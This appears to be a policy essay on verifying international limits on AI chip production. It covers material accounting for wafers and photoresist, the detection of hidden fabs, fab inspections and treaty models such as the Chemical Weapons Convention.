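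Process gases are harder to account for because fabs recycle some of them and let others pass through unreacted. Crucibles are harder still, because crystal growers usually supply many fabs and a crucible that cracks early looks the same in the accounts as one that grew a crystal for a secret project.

Wafers are more promising because inspectors can count them. A fab that bought 242,100 blanks and declared 240,000 finished wafers would have to explain the other 2,100. It could say they broke or were used for testing, but inspectors could ask to see them. An EUV machine can also count exposures, and 42,000 extra would show up in the log unless it had been altered. The fab's most plausible explanation would be rework, since fabs sometimes strip a badly printed layer and expose it again.

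The diversion would be easier to see in advanced packaging than in any of the raw inputs. The dies and memory stacks of a B200 cover at least 2,570 square millimetres, so only about 13 packages fit on one of the 300 mm wafers TSMC uses to join them. One hundred thousand chips would need roughly 8,000 of these wafers. Epoch AI estimates the year's supply at 580,000 to 625,000, so the chips would take about 1.3 per cent of it, more than ten times their share of processor wafers. That is still small compared with the uncertainty in an outside estimate, but it would be easier to find in a packaging plant's own records.

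Public data on finished chips are too rough for this purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, about ten times the number in this example.

### AI chips and phone chips from the same materials

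Instead of making extra wafers, the fab could print AI processors on wafers it has declared as phone processors. A material balance would not reveal this, because the fab would buy the declared number of blanks and use the declared amount of resist.

Enrichment changes the uranium itself, so a speck of dust can show how far a plant has enriched it. But an AI processor and a phone processor made with the same process differ mainly in the pattern on the masks. Both start as the same silicon and leave the same resist in the waste, so even a perfect chemical analysis of that waste would show only that the fab had been making chips.

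This matters more because AI chips make up a small share of advanced production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took about 10 per cent of the world's 3 and 5 nm wafers in 2025 (its other analysis puts the figure at 12 per cent). Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. A fab with large phone customers would have plenty of legitimate production among which to hide AI chips.

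If the fab switched 2,100 wafers from phone to AI processors, it would produce up to 1.3 million fewer phone processors, since a wafer holds about 610 dies of 100 square millimetres. But it could hide the shortfall by reporting a yield of 79.3 per cent when the real figure was 80. Yields change as a process matures, and companies guard them closely, so an outsider would struggle to dispute a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

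Looking at the wafers would be a much better check. A wafer of H100-sized processors has about 60 large rectangles on it and a wafer of phone processors has hundreds of small ones, so inspectors could tell them apart without understanding the circuits. They would not need to see many. Using the IAEA's sampling formula, a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of 2,100 mislabelled wafers among 240,000 requires checking

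240,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/2,100)) ≈ 263

or about five a week. This works only if inspectors choose from every wafer in the fab and the operator cannot steer them away from some. A designer could also defeat a check on size alone by dividing an AI processor into many small dies that a packaging plant joins later. Inspectors would then need to compare the pattern with an approved design.

### Looking for a hidden fab

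A government could avoid all these checks by building a fab without declaring it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide. They expect this to change if developers come to need less computing power to break an agreement, but think a secret fab would still be easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied.

Their argument is convincing for a commercial fab, but they do not test how visible a fab is. The plant in this example would need to finish only 40 wafers a week. It would still need a clean room and at least one of nearly every kind of chipmaking machine, so it could not be tiny, but it could be much smaller than anything TSMC would build.

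*Satellite images.* Koopmanschap and Barten use a detection limit published for data centres. A program by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The limit is approximate because the sample had so few small data centres. A large data centre can be recognised by cooling equipment that is too big for its building. This clue would be less useful for fabs because they occupy large buildings, which are more likely to have cooling towers anyway. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings.

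Satellite images are more useful when someone already knows where to look. The Financial Times used them to follow the construction of three chip plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The images alone would have shown only three new factories in a matching style, but the newspaper also visited the area and spoke to people familiar with the plants, who said that Huawei was behind them.

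Fabs run day and night, so their electricity use is unusually steady, but so is that of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load does not identify what is using it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. There is no such rate for fabs either, so nobody can say how many other factories inspectors would have to visit for each hidden fab they found. A hidden fab could also have its own generator and never appear in the grid's records.

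Power data are better for confirming that a known fab has closed, because inspectors know which meter to watch and what it normally shows. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests this use, among others.

*Fluorinated gases.* Some of the gas a fab uses for etching escapes, and certain fluorinated gases have few other sources, but dilution makes them hard to detect. Suppose a small fab released 100 kg of carbon tetrafluoride a year into a wind of 5 metres a second, and the plume was 2 km wide and 500 m high by the time it had travelled 10 km. The gas would add about 0.2 parts per trillion to a natural and industrial background of around 90 parts per trillion. An instrument would have to detect that change of about 0.2 per cent while the background shifted with the weather.

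The fab could burn most of the gas before releasing it, which would cut the signal by perhaps another factor of ten. Aluminium smelters also emit carbon tetrafluoride, so a smelter's emissions would mask those of a nearby fab. Air samples from a suspect site's fence would be far more informative than samples from a distant station, but inspectors could take them only after finding the site some other way.

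*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying limits on AI training, suggests watching sales of lithography machines to detect new fabs. It counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing an international register of critical tools and components and a system for tracing them. The 100,000-chip example suggests that such a register should mainly cover machines, because a lithography machine is useful for years and hard to replace, whereas 63 litres of resist would fit in a few small drums.

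Equipment purchases can reveal large-scale construction. Patel and colleagues estimate that a network of fabs linked to Huawei spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying effectively none in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest customer. Nobody could hide spending on that scale from the sellers. But a buyer can have tools sent to a warehouse and later install them in any fab it likes, according to Patel and colleagues. A plant built from second-hand or domestic machines would be even harder to trace.

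A secret fab would need experienced engineers, who may tell others about it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and in one case three people shared $83 million. A government running a secret fab could keep its staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person, but inspectors could interview only the people the government let them meet. Inspectors could also ask equipment makers which of their engineers had left and where they had gone, which might have led them to the former ASML staff in Shenzhen.

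### What customs data can show

Governments already collect customs records on both equipment and materials. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for imports far above what a country's declared facilities need. An analyst would estimate that need from the number of wafers each fab reports, subtract it from recorded imports and investigate what is left over.

The 63 litres of resist would leave no noticeable discrepancy. It would weigh roughly 63 kg, three millionths of the photoresist that China imported from Japan in the first five months of 2026, and would be worth less than $280,000 even at EUV prices of $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. A separate customs code for EUV resist would help a great deal with countries that have declared no EUV machines, because any delivery to them would be suspicious. It would help much less with a country that already has large EUV fabs.

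Import figures can also cause false alarms. An analyst relying on them alone might have mistaken South Korea's stockpiling of photoresist in July 2019 for demand from a new fab. Smugglers can hide real shipments by mislabelling them, as with the gallium that left China labelled as zinc. Import figures also omit materials that a country makes for itself, so the method would become weaker as China replaced foreign suppliers.

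The United States pairs records with visits in its Blue Lantern programme for arms exports. Officials check buyers before granting a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. Wasil and colleagues consider this a model for AI hardware. It would suit lithography machines, which an official can find and photograph years later, better than photoresist, which would be gone within months.

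None of these methods seems likely to find a small, carefully hidden fab by itself. Together they might produce enough leads to justify a visit, particularly if intelligence agencies contributed. Baker examined the four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given it special powers after the Gulf War. Ordinary inspections did not start any of the four investigations, although most of those states had no Additional Protocol in force at the time.

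### Inspecting a declared fab

Baker also describes how inspectors could check a fab at a known location, mostly by adapting methods from nuclear arms control. He does this to show that reliable checks are possible, not to recommend a policy.

To catch a fab making more chips than it reports, inspectors would install instruments on the production machines or their power supplies and monitor the fab's purchases. They would also watch its exits around the clock for undeclared shipments, a method called perimeter portal monitoring. Inspectors would also search for hidden machines and compare the building with its plans. The IAEA makes this comparison at nuclear plants and calls it design information verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using the same check to find hidden rooms in data centres, along with tamper-evident cameras.

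Wasil and colleagues suggest a simpler start, estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. This gives a very loose limit, since one EUV machine running at full speed all year could print 20 layers on about 100,000 wafers, enough for 4.8 million H100-sized processors. Counting machines would therefore help enforce a ban on new fabs, but it could not detect 100,000 extra chips from a fab that already had an EUV machine.

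The number of visits looks manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Visiting 24 advanced fabs every week would take about 1,250 a year, though memory and packaging plants would add to that. Cost depends more on whether inspectors interrupt production. Baker estimates that AI inspections would cost roughly as much as the IAEA's, relative to the world economy, but he assumes that inspectors could measure a fab's output without stopping it. He notes that costs could otherwise be much higher.

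Companies would also worry about their secrets. A fab's settings, yields and customers' designs are valuable to competitors, and some inspectors would come from countries with competing fabs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. They see this as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

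Inspectors can reduce the risk of revealing chip designs by collecting only the data they need. A sealed counter on a lithography machine could record the number of exposures without recording the pattern. A camera too coarse to capture the circuits could still measure the dies, which are nearly 30 mm across on an H100 wafer and about 10 mm on a typical phone wafer. Processors divided into small dies are the hardest case because inspectors might have to examine the design itself. A machine could compare each mask with an approved file and report only whether they match, but the fab and the inspectors would both have to trust it.

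TSMC could keep its production records private until inspectors needed them. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* suggests that the company publish a hash of its records now. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one entry would produce a different code. TSMC could later show the records to inspectors, who would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them. If TSMC hashed each batch separately, it could reveal one customer's chips without revealing another's. However, a hash could not show that the records were accurate when TSMC made them.

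The equipment also needs protection from the fab's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such devices should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, because no device can be completely tamper-proof against a determined state. That seems a reasonable standard for a fab under regular inspection, provided inspectors can return and governments have agreed what to do about a broken seal. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any fab that inspectors cannot track has to stop production.

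### Two buildings joined by a wafer bridge

Inspectors would also have to decide where one fab ends and the next begins. American export controls often set that boundary by company or address. American suppliers need a licence to sell certain goods to foreign organisations on the US Entity List, but a neighbouring company that is not on the list can buy much more freely.

Patel and colleagues describe two buildings of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in October 2024. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced processors, including AI chips. The other was not on the list and could import dual-use tools because it was supposed to run only older processes. An enclosed bridge with an automatic overhead track carried wafers between them, so the two buildings operated as one clean room for production.

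A wafer could therefore start in the listed building, cross the bridge for a step on a newly imported machine, and return. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, infer that this happened but give no direct evidence, such as a record of a particular wafer's route. Still, the automatic track between the two clean rooms must have been built to move wafers, and the American rules gave officials no way to see which wafers travelled on it.

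Other sites raised the same concern without a bridge. Pengjin High-Tech, a company not on the list, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Patel and colleagues link both to Huawei. They conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country. This would close the loophole, but it would also treat genuine makers of car chips like makers of AI processors.

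Inspectors with access to the site would have a less drastic option. They could treat both buildings as a single material balance area and count the wafers that enter and leave it, or keep two areas and count the wafers that cross the bridge. Nuclear safeguards avoid the problem in a similar way, because an agreement covers all nuclear material in a state, whichever company owns it. A licensing officer in Washington has only the buyer's name and address, and both could be correct even if SMIC moved wafers to the other building.

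## Where in the supply chain monitoring would work best

Governments could monitor the AI chip supply chain at several points, from quartz mines and photoresist plants to fabs and the data centres where the chips run. Most current proposals concentrate on fabs, chips and data centres, and few specify which materials they would cover.

### What current proposals ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty that aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead it. Under Article VI, a new inspectorate would monitor fabs and "key inputs to chip production". Inspectors would track each new AI chip to a declared data centre and look for attempts to build an unmonitored supply chain.

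The draft doesn't define "key inputs". Its commentary suggests starting with stacked memory, processor dies and later steps such as packaging, and gives EUV machines as an example of an input. A separate definition of chipmaking equipment lists only machines. Whether inspectors would monitor quartz, gases or photoresist depends on an annex that the draft leaves for later.

Under Article VI, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule is stricter for equipment because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a machine can make chips for much longer. By the same logic, photoresist that expires within months would need lighter controls than either chips or equipment.

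The IAEA measures uranium and plutonium, but for graphite and centrifuge parts it relies mostly on what states declare. Its safeguards are therefore weaker evidence than the draft suggests that inspectors can verify "a wide variety of production components and precursors". The draft's other precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, is closer to what a fab would need. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray it. AI chips would be harder to detect leaving a fab, because one person could carry dozens of them in a bag.

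Three of the draft treaty's four authors also wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same idea. The second paper rates readiness as "high" for watching for new fabs and confirming that a fab has shut down, but "medium" for inspecting working fabs and restricting equipment and materials.

One plan in that paper would pause production of new AI chips worldwide by halting cutting-edge chipmaking. Purchase records for materials would be much more useful under such a ban than under a cap, because no fab would have a good reason to buy EUV resist. But the ban would also stop production of phone processors and other non-AI chips, which account for about nine-tenths of the most advanced wafers.

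The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would start with finished chips. Each advanced AI chip would get a unique ID and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later phases would add audits and security features inside the chips. In the last phase, members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that had not accepted oversight by a new international AI agency.

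Belfield cites an estimate that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of all chips more advanced than 7 nanometres. They could still take up a tenth of the wafers, because a wafer holds about ten times as many phone dies as large AI dies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates controls early in the supply chain more favourably. Its text lists fab monitoring and equipment restrictions as deployable now and broader production controls as near-term, although its summary table puts the whole category under near-term. These ratings cover whether the technology exists, not whether a record of wafer or quartz sales would reveal a secret AI chip programme.

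The same paper warns that hardware controls work only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, and estimates that this dominance could end between about 2032 and 2036. Devices that measure computation inside the chip would take roughly six to eight years to develop and spread. Controls on machines and materials could start sooner, but they depend at least as much on concentrated supply.

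### Five control points compared

In the table below, warning time is the time from the first sign of a violation until the chips could start training a model or, for data centres, finish training one. The figures are rough. The entry for data centres comes from dividing Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips into sites of 10,000.

| Control point | Sites or items | Specific to AI? | Warning time | Effect on chips already made |
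|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Two main producers of crucible quartz, about five large resist makers | Hardly; packaging film is the best of them | About three months for resist, longer for quartz | None |
| Optics and machines | 314 EUV machines in use | Partly; most of their output is not AI chips | Probably a year or more, if the buyer is setting up a new fab | None |
| Fabs | Fewer than 24 advanced processor fabs in 2023, plus memory and packaging plants | Yes, if inspectors can see the wafers | Up to about three months | None |
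| Finished chips | About 20 million | Yes | Days or weeks | A registry can include them if owners report them |
| Data centres | About 2,000 if each held 10,000 chips | Yes | Hours to months | Inspectors can check or stop their use |

Even 2,000 data centres would be almost three times the 700 or so nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. The real number of sites could be far higher, because the draft treaty covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and clusters below 100 would probably be quite difficult to find.

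Data centres also give the least warning. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a total that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach. If the work could be divided perfectly among 100,000 H100s, they would take

2 years × 16 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2.8 hours

The most capable models take months to train, so inspectors would usually have more than a month to detect a prohibited run. But monthly visits could easily miss a smaller run, so monitoring at data centres would have to be continuous.

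Controls on materials and machines give more warning but don't affect existing chips. If every quartz mine closed tomorrow, the world would still have enough AI chips for about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips each. But existing chips will provide a smaller share of computing power as new ones are made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made during those two years would provide nine-tenths of the total by the end of the period.

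New AI chips are probably easiest to count at packaging plants and fabs, because there are few such sites and inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large stacks of fast memory. Inspectors would need to monitor existing chips at data centres. A register of EUV machines would help guard against undeclared fabs. Material records would mainly provide leads for inspectors to follow up.

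### The American rule on remote access

Governments have so far put more effort into chips than into the materials behind them. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that extends chip controls to data centres in other countries. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the American export control agency explains that companies could otherwise get around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in a third country. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.)

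The full rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is

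12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

or 47 times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre that later starts serving such customers above the threshold needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Other provisions require licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and make it harder for fabs and packaging companies to show that a customer's advanced chip is not meant for data centres.

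One government has made this choice, and nobody can yet tell how well it works. The rule relies mainly on companies to find out who their customers are, and a data centre operator could be deceived about who is really renting its chips. But the rule addresses changes in who rents a chip, which controls on materials cannot. The same chip can be legal one month and need a licence the next because a different company is renting it, and records of photoresist sales would not show the change.

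### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

Inspecting fabs would be more like inspecting chemical plants than nuclear sites, because an ordinary chemical plant can make harmless products or ingredients for weapons, much as a fab can make phone chips or AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for its 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

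The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, based roughly on how much industry uses them and how relevant they are to chemical warfare, according to UK government guidance (2016). Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and related substances with little or no other use. Schedule 3 includes chemicals with large commercial uses, such as phosgene, a poison gas also used to make plastics. Plants that make other organic chemicals must also be open to inspection, because many of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

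Inspections in most categories start above a set annual quantity. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists these quantities in *Thresholds* and also gives the notice periods below. The inspection counts come from OPCW (2025).

| Type of plant | Annual quantity above which inspections apply | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 42 |
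| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 137 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year to declare their production. Governments also report how much their country produced, and how much it imported from and exported to each other country. The OPCW can therefore compare an exporter's figure with the importer's.

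The inspections are short and infrequent. They last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension, and no site has to accept more than two a year. Each country also has an annual limit of three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. This limit covers both Schedule 3 plants and those that make other organic chemicals. A country with 340 declared sites would reach the maximum, and each site could be inspected about once every 17 years on average.

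During these visits, inspectors check whether the plant's activities match its declaration and whether it is making any Schedule 1 chemicals, without trying to account for every kilogram. The equivalent at an ordinary fab would be to look for AI chips among the wafers.

### Which chip inputs would fit

Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a poor model for photoresist because its 30-tonne threshold is too high and applies only to producers. A fab that finishes 20,000 advanced wafers a month might use only about 7 tonnes of EUV resist a year. Schedule 2 is a better fit because its inspections cover plants that "produce, process or consume" a listed chemical, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Similar rules could apply to both the resist maker and the fab.

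A one-tonne threshold would cover that fab but not a small plant that used 63 litres of photoresist (roughly 63 kg) to make 100,000 AI chips. A 10 kg threshold would cover both. A government hiding a fab would not declare it at any threshold, so inspectors would have to look for photoresist that a supplier reported selling but no buyer reported receiving.

Chip inputs could go into three groups, according to how closely they are tied to advanced chips:

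| Group | Possible inputs | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all use is in advanced chipmaking | EUV photoresist, EUV mask blanks | Producers and users, from very small quantities |
| Mostly used for chips, but of many kinds | ArF photoresist, tungsten hexafluoride, laser-grade neon, packaging film | Producers and large users |
| Large uses outside chipmaking | Crucible quartz, nitrogen trifluoride, helium | Producers only, with exports by country |

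EUV mirrors and machines don't need a schedule based on weight, because inspectors can count them.

Exporters selling Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the convention must obtain a certificate that names the final user, states the use and rules out resale. China already requires similar promises from buyers of gallium.

Like nuclear accounting, the convention is weak because it relies heavily on an honest first declaration. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes how the organisation found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration over 11 years. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, an idea that the draft AI treaty copies, but none did so in 2024.

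A chip inspectorate would also need to do more work at each site. The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. Weekly visits of that size to 24 advanced fabs would take almost 14,000 inspector-days a year, about six times the OPCW's total for those inspections.

### Political objections

In return for countries giving up nuclear weapons, the NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament. Peaceful and military uses are harder to separate for AI chips, and a country that accepted limits on them would also give up some of their civilian benefits.

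Supporters of a chip agreement reply that access to chips could be the reward for joining. The draft treaty would normally let members buy AI chips and keep using existing AI services, while sellers would normally refuse countries outside it. This might persuade chip importers to join, but many would only keep access they already have. Belfield accepts that critics could see it as unfair that only some countries may have advanced chips, and expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by applying the same ban to every member. A production cap that also bound the United States and China would be easier to defend than a rule that limits chips to approved owners.

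Suppliers are also rivals, and a government that licenses an input can use the licence as leverage. The two proposals address this problem differently. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely at first, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. The draft treaty describes China's participation as essential, because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

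An agreement among allies could restrict EUV machines and most advanced photoresist. It could not put inspectors in a Chinese fab, so the draft treaty is right that verifying a limit on AI chips requires China's participation. But if the United States and China could veto each other's equipment purchases, each could easily end up blocking all of them, unless the two countries first agreed on published conditions for approving sales.

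Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and its disputed status would complicate any treaty that included China. Nuclear safeguards offer a useful precedent, since Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

Controls may also encourage buyers to develop substitutes. Belfield replied in 2024 that existing export controls already create this incentive and that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years or even decades away. That estimate still seems reasonable for EUV optics, but less so for materials, since South Korea quickly began producing its own hydrogen fluoride. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones let buyers evade them.

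Monitoring that doesn't restrict sales gives buyers less reason to look for substitutes, but it would not preserve today's concentration of suppliers forever. The IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on its standard inspection agreement. A chip inspectorate founded in 2027 that took as long would have one in 2040, after even the later estimate of when concentration might fade. Building the system around inspections of fabs and data centres would be safer, because these can work regardless of who supplied the quartz and photoresist.

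Companies also have secrets to protect. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason in the 1990s, and chip companies might do the same. The chemical industry's experience is more encouraging. The UN's disarmament office reports that the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024, so China has long accepted international inspectors in commercial plants.

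The convention's rules for Schedule 3 plants protect trade secrets. Plants report their output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors may look at the outside of the reaction vessels, and they see records only if the inspected country agrees. A photoresist maker could probably accept similar terms, since it could report weights and customers without revealing its recipes.

Fabs' secrets would be harder to protect this way. Five days' notice would give a fab time to move undeclared wafers elsewhere, and an inspector who saw only the outside of the machines would learn nothing about which chips the fab was making. To count AI chips, inspectors would need to come more often, with less warning, and look at the wafers. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle at fabs than at their suppliers' plants, although inspecting fabs would reveal much more.
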